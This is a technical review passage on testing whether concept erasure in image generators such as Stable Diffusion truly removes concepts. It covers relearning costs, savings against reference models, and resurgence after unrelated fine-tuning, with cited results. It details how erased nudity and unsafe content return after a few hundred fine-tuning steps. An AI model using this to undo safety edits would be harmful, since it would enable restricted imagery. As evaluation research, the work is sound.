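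Their definition of memory also doesn't match this report's definition of removal. They count a model as remembering a concept if it can generate it with reasonable likelihood, whether it learned to do so from pictures of the concept or by generalising from other pictures. A model trained on houses and towers but never on churches might therefore count as remembering churches.

Later tests have supported the finding. *ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) reports results for latent inversion on everyday categories such as birds, cats and trucks. With full access to the erased model, the concept returned in over 50% of cases in nearly every category, even with an empty prompt. Without access to the erased model's weights, the rate with an empty prompt was still above 50% for most categories. An empty prompt removes the help that the concept's name provides, but the biggest source of help remains, because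 the starting noise still comes from a picture of the concept.

### Giving the same help to a model with nothing to recover

Testers can control for the supplied information by giving several erased models identical help. In the completion test after five steps, UCE drew the concept in 42.7% of images and gradient ascent in 1.1%. The unfinished latents alone cannot explain this gap, so UCE's weights must have contributed something that the weights after gradient ascent did not. To rule out general damage as the cause, testers can check that both models can complete unfinished pictures of unrelated objects. Comparing models this way works less well for SAE-Audit, which selects features and tunes the strength separately for each erased model. In that test, cats came back more often after UCE than after ESD-u, but the two models received different directions.

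The tester can also reduce the help, by handing over the latent after fewer steps or lowering the strength of an added direction, and plot the recovery rate at each level together with a control. If the concept returns after very little help, the erased model probably kept most of what it needs to draw it. If it returns only after ten steps by the original model, the latent may already have contained much of the picture. To control for this, the tester can have the original model start a cat and then finish the picture with "dog" in the prompt, which shows how often the latent produces a cat regardless of the remaining steps.

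The most direct control is still a reference model never trained on the concept, but the tester has to choose it carefully for frozen-weight tests. An unfinished latent or inverted starting noise works with any model that uses the same autoencoder. An added direction does not, because separately trained models arrange their activations differently, and a vector that represents "cat" in one may represent nothing in another. The reference's failure to draw the concept would then be uninformative.

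Using an invented concept avoids this problem. The tester builds the direction from a model fine-tuned on a made-up animal and adds it to the model from before the fine-tuning, which has never seen the animal. The two models share almost all their weights, so the direction should have a similar meaning in both. If the earlier model draws the animal, the direction supplied it. The rate at which this happens would be the baseline for the same test on an erased copy of the fine-tuned model. The comparisons in the first table lack this baseline. Their random features and directions for other concepts show that a direction must be specific to the concept to help, but such a direction might work just as well on a model that had never learned the concept.

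## Counting the steps and images needed to relearn the concept

Anyone who downloads an erased model can train it further, so a developer who publishes the weights needs to know how much training brings the concept back. Tests on frozen weights do not measure this. The relearning cost is the number of fine-tuning steps, or of example images, the erased model needs before its recovery rate passes a set threshold. A low relearning cost may mean that the edit left most of the concept in place, but it may also mean that the concept is easy to learn.

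### Relearn time in classifiers and language models

The measure comes from research on making image classifiers forget part of their training data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto used it in 2020 and called it relearn time. They trained the edited classifier on the forgotten examples again and counted the passes through those examples until its error on them was about as low as the original classifier's.

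A few years later, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues built the comparison with a never-trained model into the measure and called the result the anamnesis index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{k_{\text{erased}}}{k_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of training steps a classifier needs to come within a small margin of the original's accuracy on the forgotten classes, and the reference is a classifier trained from scratch without those classes. An index near 1 means that the edited classifier relearns no faster than the reference, and an index near 0 means that it relearns almost at once. The index can exceed 1, for instance when the edit has damaged the network.

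Language models show the same weakness. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that models which appear to have forgotten something recover their original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning, and concludes that the information was suppressed.

The test is harder to run on an image generator than on a classifier. A tester can compute a classifier's accuracy on a labelled test set in seconds, but has to generate a few hundred images at every checkpoint to measure a generator's recovery rate, and rely on a detector to judge them. The tester also has to make more choices about the training, and several of them can change which erasure method performs best.

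### Running a relearning test

The training usually follows the standard denoising objective, which adjusts the erased model's weights $\theta$ to predict the noise $\epsilon$ added to an image of the concept with caption $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

The images can be photographs or pictures generated by the original model. A tester can easily generate thousands of pictures with matching captions, but they show the concept as the model drew it before erasure, so training on them probably leads back to the old weights more directly than training on photographs would. Photographs, or pictures from an unrelated generator, are better for measuring how quickly an outsider could restore the concept.

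The tester should record the number of distinct images separately from the number of steps. A run of 100 steps with one image per step uses at most 100 images, while 100 steps on five images repeat each one about twenty times. Repeating the run with, say, 1, 5, 20 and 100 images shows how many images the model needs to relearn the concept. Captions that use the concept's name test whether training can reconnect the name to the concept, while captions that use an invented word test whether the model can draw the concept under a new name. As in the other tests, the evaluation should use held-out scenes.

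Next the tester decides which weights may change. Training the whole denoiser is the most permissive choice. A cheaper one is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ beside it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $a$ is a scaling constant. A matrix with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has about 1.6 million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 10,240, or 160 times fewer. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the erased one before the first step.

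The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each step. The best choice is the highest rate at which the never-trained reference learns the concept without getting worse at unrelated prompts. Tuning the rate on one of the erased models gives that model an advantage over the others.

During training, the tester saves copies of the model at fixed steps, such as 0, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and generates images from the same prompts and seeds with each copy. Plotted against the step, the recovery rate $r(k)$ forms a recovery curve. The relearning cost for a threshold $\tau$ is the first step at which the curve reaches it:

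$$C(\tau) = \min\{k : r(k) \ge \tau\}$$

With 200 images per checkpoint, a rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about seven points on either side, so a checkpoint can cross the threshold too early by chance. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold and repeating the training with several seeds both reduce this risk. If the curve never reaches the threshold, the result is "more than 400 steps", and treating it as 400 when averaging it with other methods' step counts would understate the depth.

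### Two fine-tuning tests of ESD and UCE

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects (such as chain saws, churches and golf balls) and the styles of five painters from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then fine-tuned the resulting models.

One test uses DreamBooth, a personalization method that teaches a generator a new subject, such as someone's own dog, from a small set of pictures. It ties the subject to a rare word and trains on two kinds of image at once:

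$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{subject}}, t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\rVert^2$$

The left-hand term trains the model on pictures of the subject, with a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the rare word. The other term trains it on ordinary pictures of the wider class, which keeps it from, for example, drawing every dog as the subject dog. Liu and Zhang ran 500 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with $\lambda = 1$, training the denoiser and optionally the text encoder.

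The other test runs ESD in reverse. It trains the attention layers of the denoiser for about 200 steps at a rate of $10^{-5}$, towards this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \hat\epsilon(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,[\,\hat\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t)\,]$$

Here $c$ names the concept, as in "a photo of a church", $c^*$ names something broader, as in "a photo of a building", $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the prediction of a fixed model. The notation suggests that this is the original model, although Liu and Zhang also describe the test as drawing on signals within the erased model. The results fit the original model better. If an erased model had reached the ESD target, the bracketed difference would have the opposite sign, so training towards it would push the concept further away. After the test, an image classifier also recognised each object about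 as often in the ESD models' images as in the original's, with the springer at 89.75% compared with 89.25% and the French horn at 100% compared with 99.75%. If the original model does supply the target, near-complete recovery shows mainly that 200 steps are enough to copy its predictions back into the erased model.

These are the classifier's average recognition rates for the ten objects:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
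|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | – | – |
| Erased with ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| Erased with UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

ESD's erasure looks shallower than UCE's under reversed ESD and deeper under DreamBooth. The averages include two objects that should have been excluded. The classifier recognises only 6.75% of the original model's cassette players, so there is almost nothing to recover. UCE had not erased golf balls, which the classifier still found in 68.5% of images before any fine-tuning. Aladawi and colleagues also found that UCE failed to erase golf balls, so the failure may have more to do with the object than with the particular checkpoint. DreamBooth then lowered the golf-ball rate to 15%, which cannot reflect how much of the concept the weights held. The ranking still flips without these two objects. The rates after reversed ESD are 82.7% for ESD and 49.3% for UCE,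 and after DreamBooth they are 53.9% and 69.8%.

Taking the better of the two test results for each object removes much of the disagreement. Across all ten objects, ESD then averages 76.7% and UCE 68.0%, both close to the original's 74.9%. This choice inflates the figures a little, but it is closer to what a determined user would do, and it suggests that a few hundred steps can recover most of the objects after either method.

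After DreamBooth, the classifier recognised some of the recovered objects more often than it had in the original model's images. It recognised chain saws in 98.5% of the UCE model's images, compared with 77.25% of the original model's. The model cannot have recovered more than it had, so the extra accuracy presumably came from the training pictures.

The style results are harder to use. Liu and Zhang scored them by CLIP similarity between the images and a description of the style. For the ESD models, the average fell from 0.219 to 0.093 after erasure and returned to 0.217 after reversed ESD, which is a believable full recovery. After DreamBooth, the average rose to 0.666, with 0.971 for Caravaggio. Image-text similarities are rarely that high. In a 2026 comparison of erasure methods, the original Stable Diffusion reaches only about 0.26 on ordinary captions by the same kind of score. The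 DreamBooth scores probably reflect some other comparison or a different scale, and should not count as recovery beyond the original.

Liu and Zhang also timed the fine-tuning on the cassette player, at about 245 seconds for DreamBooth and 369 for reversed ESD on one consumer graphics card. These times are useful as an order of magnitude, but no recovery threshold stopped the runs, so they don't measure how long recovery took. Because each test has a single end point, the results also don't give an exact relearning cost. They only show that it was at most about 200 steps for the objects that had fully returned by then.

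### How quickly Van Gogh's style returned

The 2026 comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, also reports recovery over time. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with six methods and then tried to restore it. One of the six is their own, CeFlune, which finds the linear layers that respond differently to the concept's name than to an empty prompt and retrains only those.

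Li and colleagues froze each erased model and trained new rank-4 adapters on the denoiser's attention layers, at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The original model generated the 2,000 training images, ten for each of 200 prompts. Each run had 100 steps with one image per step, so it used at most 100 of these images. They tested on 200 separate prompts for which the original model had drawn Van Gogh's style every time in a screening round, so the ceiling on the score is close to 100%. They counted the style as present if Van Gogh was among an artist classifier's ten most likely answers.

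CeFlune's erasure looked the most thorough at the start but was reversed very quickly. The share of its images without the style fell from 99% to 6.5% by step 50 and to 0% by step 100. ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune (which removes selected weights) and SPM (which adds small adapters) ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn's share fell only from 92% to 72.5%. The number of its images showing the style rose from 16 to 55 out of 200 after 100 steps, so the training clearly had an effect, but a slow one.

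AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, whereas the adapters were all in the denoiser, so it may not be the deepest erasure of the six even though this result suggests it is. Li and colleagues count six linear layers and 7.09 million parameters in AdvUnlearn's edit for another concept, parachutes, which is the size of one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. If the Van Gogh version has the same form, the denoiser can still produce Van Gogh's style as well as before, but no longer receives the vectors that would prompt it to.

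In that case the curve for AdvUnlearn measures how long an intact denoiser takes to learn that a new set of vectors means Van Gogh. The other five methods edit the denoiser, so the adapters could cancel those edits near where they were made. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, and their experiment can't confirm this account. A tester could check it by putting the adapters in the text encoder instead and seeing whether the style returns as fast as it did for the other methods. The tester could also repeat the original run with the old encoder layer restored, where recovery should be complete at step 0. If the style were still missing at that point, the Van Gogh edit must have reached the denoiser.

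The slow relearning curve still matters to a developer who worries about people fine-tuning a published model without thinking about its text encoder, but it is not evidence that the style is gone from the model.

Relearning also works on newer architectures. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the average rate of explicit nudity from 7.6% to 50.5% across six erasure methods on FLUX.1-dev.

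### Any model can learn a new subject quickly

The most serious objection to all these results is that they might look much the same if the erasure had been perfect. DreamBooth relies on a generator's ability to learn a subject it has never seen from a handful of pictures. For this reason, Pham and colleagues did not let their attacker change the weights. If a generator can learn an unfamiliar dog in a few hundred steps, then relearning golf balls in a few hundred steps is very weak evidence that it had kept the concept.

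Liu and Zhang describe a potential paradox in which personalization can restore whatever erasure removes. They treat a concept's return as a sign of incomplete erasure. Under their formal criterion, a concept is not genuinely removed if some small change to the weights and the prompt gives it a probability above zero. A model that never saw the concept would also fail this test, since fine-tuning it is a small change. No model could pass unless the criterion compared the size of the change with the change needed to teach the concept to a model that never saw it.

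The reply is to measure what a newcomer needs. Hermann Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem in the 1880s when he studied his own memory for lists of syllables, because he could often no longer recite a list but could learn it again faster than a new one. He took the time saved as the measure of what he had kept. For an erased model, savings is the share of the never-trained reference's learning cost that the model is spared:

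$$S(\tau) = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{erased}}(\tau)}{C_{\text{reference}}(\tau)}$$

This score is 1 minus the anamnesis index. It is 100% for a model that draws the concept at step 0, and 0% for one that learns it no faster than the reference. The tested model and the reference have to train on the same images with the same settings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester erases golf balls with methods A and B, has a reference model whose training data contained no golf balls, and fine-tunes all three. The table shows the share of images in which the detector finds a golf ball:

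| Steps | Method A | Method B | Never-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 42% | 30% | 6% |
| 200 | 51% | 60% | 30% |
| 300 | 60% | 74% | 48% |
| 400 | 66% | 80% | 60% |

At a threshold of 30%, A needs 50 steps, B needs 100 and the reference needs 200. The savings are 1 − 50/200 = 75% for A and 1 − 100/200 = 50% for B, so A seems to have kept more of the concept. At a threshold of 60%, A needs 300 steps, B needs 200 and the reference needs 400. The savings are now 25% for A and 50% for B, so B seems to have kept more. Perhaps A kept the rough appearance of a golf ball, which returns quickly, but lost the details that make it convincing in most scenes. The whole curve is worth publishing because neither threshold alone would show this.

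The raw number of steps or images needed for relearning can make erasure look shallower or deeper than it is. If the erased model needs 30 steps and the reference needs 35, relearning is very fast, but the savings are only 14%, and the edit may have removed nearly everything specific to the concept. If the erased model needs 300 steps and the reference needs 1,200, relearning looks slow, but the savings are 75%. The same calculation works for images, so an erased model that needs 4 images where the reference needs 20 has savings of 80%.

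Savings become imprecise when the reference also learns quickly, as it probably would for an object made of familiar shapes. If the reference needs 40 steps and checkpoints are saved every 10, savings can only be measured in increments of 25 percentage points. The tester then needs more frequent checkpoints or a lower learning rate.

Savings are negative when the erased model relearns the concept more slowly than the reference. This may be because the edit damaged the model, or because the developer applied hardening, which is extra training that makes an erased concept harder to relearn. Teaching the erased model something unrelated helps to tell these causes apart. If the original model learns an invented animal in 150 steps and the erased model takes 300, then much of the erased model's slowness with golf balls probably comes from general damage.

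The reference still takes the most work to produce. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Li and colleagues include one, so nobody can compute savings from their results. The full calculation is possible with a small retrained model or an invented concept. For a real painter like Van Gogh, the tester can instead teach the original model an obscure painter's style that it cannot yet produce, with the same number of images and steps. If that took about as long as relearning Van Gogh's style, the relearning would be weak evidence of suppression. If it took ten times as long, the evidence would be fairly strong, though one style may simply be harder to learn than another.

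### Settings that change the ranking

Lowering the learning rate need not change the comparison. When rates are already low, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps for every model. If the erased model needed 100 steps and the reference 400, they now need 200 and 800, and the savings stay at 75%. The ratio is unreliable at extreme rates. At a very high rate, a few steps overwrite so much that the erased model and the reference learn the concept almost equally fast, so every erasure method looks deep. At a very low rate, the concept does not return within the training budget.

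Relearning tests are harder to compare when they use different learning rates. Adam, the optimiser in both of Liu and Zhang's tests, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. A weight can therefore move by about 0.0005 in the DreamBooth test, which runs 500 steps at $10^{-6}$, and by about 0.002, four times as far, in the reversed ESD test, which runs 200 steps at $10^{-5}$. This may partly explain why the ESD models recovered less fully under DreamBooth, but the tests also differ in their images, their training target and the layers they train, and the results cannot separate these causes. A tester who wants to compare tests should run each at several rates, for example three times higher and three times lower than the chosen one, and report the lowest relearning cost for each model.

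The choice of trainable weights can change a method's relearning cost from the highest in a comparison to the lowest. In the Van Gogh comparison, AdvUnlearn has the highest cost when only adapters in the denoiser are trained, but it would probably have the lowest if the tester could train the text encoder. The choice may also bias comparisons among methods that edit the denoiser, because training only cross-attention can directly reverse edits made there but has to work around edits made elsewhere. The safest practice is to report the cost for several sets of trainable weights and use the lowest to judge how easily the concept returns, since a user with the model's weights can choose which ones to train.

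The number of steps needed to relearn a concept depends on the threshold, partly because some methods start above it. In the main erasure results of Li and colleagues, which use the same evaluation prompts, the style was still present in 56.5% of UCE's images, 46.5% of SPM's and 25.5% of ConceptPrune's, compared with 10% for ESD, 8% for AdvUnlearn and 1% for CeFlune. With a threshold of 25%, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune therefore need no relearning steps, and AdvUnlearn passes within 100 steps. With a threshold of 50%, only UCE starts above it, and AdvUnlearn needs more than 100 steps. With a threshold of 90%, CeFlune passes by step 50, while at least one of the methods that started with far more Van Gogh-style images has still not passed at step 100.

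Models that need no relearning belong in the separate count of failed erasures. For the rest, a reasonable default threshold is halfway between the erased model's rate at step 0 and the original model's rate. Each model then has to recover half of what it lost, but the absolute threshold differs between models, so the tester should also report results for at least one fixed threshold.

The detector counts the style as present when Van Gogh is among the classifier's top ten guesses. This rule is lenient, and a painting with heavy brushwork in no particular artist's style might pass. Requiring Van Gogh to be the top guess would lower every curve, possibly some more than others. A tester who saves the classifier's scores for every image can recompute the curves under a stricter rule without new training.

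### Training on some instances and testing on others

Savings depend on a reference that often does not exist. Another design, which Deeb and Roger proposed for language models in 2024, avoids this problem by testing for knowledge that the fine-tuning data cannot have supplied. They took models that had unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts and asked about the others. Because none of the facts can be guessed from the others, correct answers about the held-out facts must come from information that was still in the weights. In their tests, the fine-tuned models recovered most of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

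The design needs instances that are independent of each other, which rules out using pictures of a single kind of object. A model trained on five pictures of golf balls learns what any golf ball looks like, so if it then draws a new golf ball in a new scene, that may only show that the training worked. Similarly, a model trained on Van Gogh's sunflowers learns a good deal about his cypresses. Celebrities are better suited, because a model learns nothing about one person's face from another's. Named buildings are also better suited, as are painters who have little in common, though to a lesser degree.

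A tester could erase 50 celebrities at once, as Tian and colleagues did, fine-tune the erased model on captioned photographs of 25 of them, and then prompt it with the names of the other 25. Suppose a face detector recognises these held-out people in 90% of the original model's images, 1% of the erased model's images before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. The fine-tuning photographs included none of their faces, so the erased model must have kept them, and the edit had blocked the names. The same run also gives an ordinary relearning curve for the 25 people in the photographs, which the tester can compare with the curve for the held-out people.

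For objects, the tester can erase a broad category such as dogs, fine-tune the model on beagles, and then ask for poodles. If the model draws poodles, that suggests its knowledge of them survived the erasure. This test is less conclusive, because a model that has relearned beagles could draw them with curly fur. Asking people or a classifier to tell poodles from similar breeds makes such an image less likely to pass.

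If the held-out instances return, that is strong evidence of suppression. Their failure to return is only weak evidence against it, because the outcome also depends on how the erasure method works. Many methods fine-tune one set of weights for the whole list of concepts, so training on half the list may undo the shared change for the rest. MACE and UCE edit each concept separately, so relearning 25 faces might leave the edits for the other 25 in place even if every face is still in the denoiser. If the held-out people don't return, the tester should fine-tune on them too and see how quickly they do.

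The held-out design also differs from resurgence, which *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) studies, because it gives the model some information about the suppressed category. In resurgence, the fine-tuning images do not show the erased concept at all.

Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust for facts a model learned in late fine-tuning than for facts from its main training. If image generators behave the same way, tests on an invented concept will overstate how deeply a method erases golf balls or Van Gogh. Researchers who measure savings of 10% on an invented animal would then have reason to run the held-out test on real faces before trusting the method with them.

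## Relearning from images that do not show the concept

Resurgence is the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning on images that do not show it. It is better evidence of suppression than fast relearning is, because a model retrained on pictures of golf balls could be learning to draw them from those pictures. Portraits of George Takei and Kate Upton contain nothing about Jennifer Aniston's face. If an erased model can draw her after training on such portraits, her face was almost certainly still in the weights and the edit had only blocked access to it.

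Like the held-out design, this test often works without a reference model that was never trained on the concept, since a model that never saw Jennifer Aniston will not learn to draw her from images of ten other celebrities.

The test also resembles how people use published models. They fine-tune them on their own pictures, usually with no interest in the erased concept, and may bring it back by accident.

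### Seven methods and four kinds of concept

The broadest experiment is in *Unstable Unlearning*, by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues at MIT. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, fine-tuned each erased model on other images from the same domain, and compared detection rates before and after fine-tuning. Most runs trained LoRA adapters for 1,000 steps, but for UCE they trained all the weights.

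In the celebrity test, 100 people were erased at once, and the model was then fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten others. In the object test, automobiles, ships and birds were erased, and the fine-tuning used about 40 pictures of things such as trout, bees, roses and oak trees. In the Iron Man test, the training pictures showed other characters, such as Simba and Gandalf. The last test covered unsafe content (hate, violence, harassment and self-harm) and used training prompts that a classifier had never flagged as inappropriate.

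SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. EraseDiff is the method that Cho and colleagues call EDiff in their comparison. The table gives the share of images in which the detector found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
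| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 35.5% | 0% → 10.0% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 0% → 13.3% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The celebrity results are the most informative because the faces are independent of each other and the detector has a known ceiling, recognising more than 99% of the celebrities that the original model draws. Assuming a ceiling of 99%, the model erased with ESD regained 95% of the accuracy lost to erasure, compared with 70% for EraseDiff, 37% for MACE and 0.3% for UCE.

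The other columns need more caution. SalUn had hardly erased the objects, and UCE had hardly erased the unsafe content, so those pairings belong with the failed erasures. The Iron Man rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about thirty images per model. If so, a rise from 0% to 10% is three images. Unsafe content is the weakest case, because a model can assemble a violent scene from people, weapons and red paint even if it kept nothing that the edit targeted.

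On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only ESD, SDD and UCE. The results for celebrities were much the same, with ESD's rate rising from 29.1% to 92.9% and UCE's from 0.2% to 0.4%. Iron Man did not return after erasure with ESD on this version.

They generated the fine-tuning pictures with a model they do not name. If it was the original model, training on its pictures could have moved the erased model back toward the original weights, as in ordinary relearning. However, it's hard to see how 250 pictures of ten people could contain information about the faces of a hundred others.

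### How little fine-tuning it takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data and the number of steps for one model, from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. The detector found the erased people in 16% of images after 1,000 steps on 50 images, and in 12% after only 20 steps on 250 images. More data and more steps both raised the rate. These figures need to be compared with the rate before fine-tuning, which was 4.2% for MACE's model with 100 erased celebrities, so the effect after 20 steps is real but probably modest.

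The more concepts ESD erased, the more strongly they came back. This may be because the names share the retrained weights. With many names to erase, the simplest thing for the model to learn may be a general rule that celebrity names should not produce particular faces, and training on pictures of ten named celebrities directly contradicts that rule. But SalUn and SDD also retrain shared weights, and the number of erased concepts made no clear difference for them.

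Fine-tuning can also make an erased concept reappear in response to prompts that don't name it, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence. In one example, a model was fine-tuned on unrelated objects after MACE had erased five kinds of object from it, and the prompt "A photo of an airplane" then produced an automobile, one of the five. Incidental resurgence was rare: the highest rate was 0.77% over 2,000 prompts, for SDD, and they found none for EraseDiff, SHS or SalUn. A tester who uses only prompts that name the erased concept would miss it.

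### A linear model of resurgence

*Unstable Unlearning* also offers a theory, based on a denoiser simple enough to analyse exactly. The denoiser is a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy input $x_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}_t(W) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W x_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is a fine-tuning image and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of it remains at step $t$, so a small $\alpha_t$ means a very noisy input. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$, the forgotten subspace, and the matrix $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in it. Erasure has succeeded when $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$. The gradients from the fine-tuning images span another subspace $\mathcal{S}$, and $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$, measures how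 far the two overlap. Two lower bounds follow:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \lVert P_{\mathcal{C}}\Delta W\rVert \ge \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

The bound on the gradient shows how strongly fine-tuning pushes on the forgotten subspace. The bound on $\Delta W$, the resulting change in the weights, depends also on the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. In this model the curvature depends on $\lambda$, the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along the forgotten directions. (The paper's main statement of this bound has an extra factor of 2, but its proof gives the version above.)

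Suppose that $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.04$. The gradient bound is then 2 × 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the fine-tuning images vary a lot along the forgotten directions, with $\lambda = 3$, the weights move by at least 0.14/2 = 0.07. If the images hardly vary there, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights move by at least 0.14/0.55 = 0.26. The same gradient moves the weights almost four times as far in the second case because the loss is flatter, so a small overlap could have a large effect.

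The bounds do not quite support Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two subspaces overlap at all. Because $\gamma$ is a smallest eigenvalue, it is zero whenever any direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$. This always happens when the fine-tuning images span more directions than the concept does, and the bounds are then zero however much the subspaces overlap.

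When $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, the gradient along $\mathcal{C}$ is exactly $P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla\mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_{\mathcal{C}}$, whatever the images show. The noise has a component in every direction, and the erased matrix predicts none of it along $\mathcal{C}$, so training on any images will change the weights there. For images with no content along $\mathcal{C}$, the best value is $W = 1/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ in those directions. A denoiser with this value treats everything along $\mathcal{C}$ as noise and subtracts it, so it still wouldn't draw the concept. A change in the weights in the forgotten subspace therefore doesn't by itself show that the concept has returned.

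The assumption $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$ also describes removal, because it means the weights have no component in the forgotten subspace. The theory may help explain why later training disturbs an edit, but it cannot explain how training on pictures of ten other people brought back a hundred faces.

A better explanation is that the edit leaves most of the structure in place and disconnects it from the prompt. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that after machine unlearning, the hidden features survive in many models and only the final classifier is misaligned with them. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about language models, argues that fine-tuning reconnects existing structure because that is easier than rebuilding it. If image generators work in the same way, pictures of ten named people may be enough to restore the general link between names and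 faces.

### Revival points

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, studied how the choice of fine-tuning images affects the return of erased concepts. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the erased models on ten related concepts, one after another, starting with the closest as measured by an embedding model. For golf balls, a language model suggested the list, which runs from golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges through tennis balls and soccer balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards.

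George and colleagues used 50 images per concept and trained for 8 passes over each set, for a total of 500 images and 4,000 image presentations over the whole sequence. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 3, a different generator from the one under test. Because a picture of a golf tee can easily include a golf ball, they used negative prompts to keep the erased concept out and a classifier to discard any image in which it still appeared.

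The revival point is the number of concepts a model must be fine-tuned on before it meets two conditions at once. Its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, must be within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier must find the erased concept in at least 30% of its images. For golf balls, the revival point was 3 for SalUn and 4 for ESD-u, while UCE, MACE and Receler never reached it. The classifier found golf balls in 0% of the ESD-u model's images before fine-tuning, 34% after four concepts and 54% after all ten, compared with 98% of the original model's images.

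Revival points are imprecise because George and colleagues evaluated each checkpoint on about 100 images. For 30 positives in 100 images, the exact 95% confidence interval is 21% to 40%. For Van Gogh under ESD-u, the classifier detected the style in 29% of the images after four concepts, and the revival point was 5. One more positive image would probably have made it 4.

The double threshold can also miss a concept's return. The detection rate for MACE's nudity model rose from 16% to 68% after four concepts and 70% after ten. George and colleagues still record no revival, because the CLIP score stayed at 0.23, far below the original model's 0.32. They also record none for Receler, whose rate for nudity rose from 0% to 61%. The low scores probably mean that the images match their prompts badly in other ways. A CLIP threshold makes sense for golf balls, where a high score depends on the picture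 containing one, but for nudity the score mostly reflects general damage. For a developer who wants to know whether nudity came back, the detector's rate alone is the better measure.

The paper describes golf balls as clearly reviving in the sample pictures from all six methods it illustrates, including UCE and MACE, which the table marks as never reviving. Both can be true, since the final golf-ball rates were 11% for UCE and 15% for MACE. Whether such a model counts as revived depends on the threshold, so the full curve is more informative than the revival point.

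### How unrelated the images were

*The Illusion of Unlearning* claims in its abstract that concepts revive even after fine-tuning on general or unrelated prompts. Its fine-tuning sequences do not test this directly, because they start with the closest concepts. In the golf ball sequence, the model trains on golf clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf before yoga mats. A revival point of 4 for golf balls therefore means that pictures of golf without the ball were enough to revive the concept.

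Those pictures still show where golf balls occur, and a picture of a driving range may include distant white dots that the screening classifier misses. The test prompts describe scenes such as a golf ball on a tee at sunrise. A never-trained reference fine-tuned on the same 200 images might draw white balls on tees, and the classifier, which was trained to distinguish golf balls from related objects, might count a few as golf balls.

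The problem is worse for Van Gogh. The sequence begins with "vivid and expressive landscape" and continues with Fauvism, Impressionism and Expressionism, while the test prompts mention swirling clouds, starry skies and sunflowers alongside the painter's name. A model could combine these to produce something close to a Van Gogh without having kept his style. The celebrity and object tests in *Unstable Unlearning* are more convincing, since images of a bee or a trout give a model little help in drawing an automobile.

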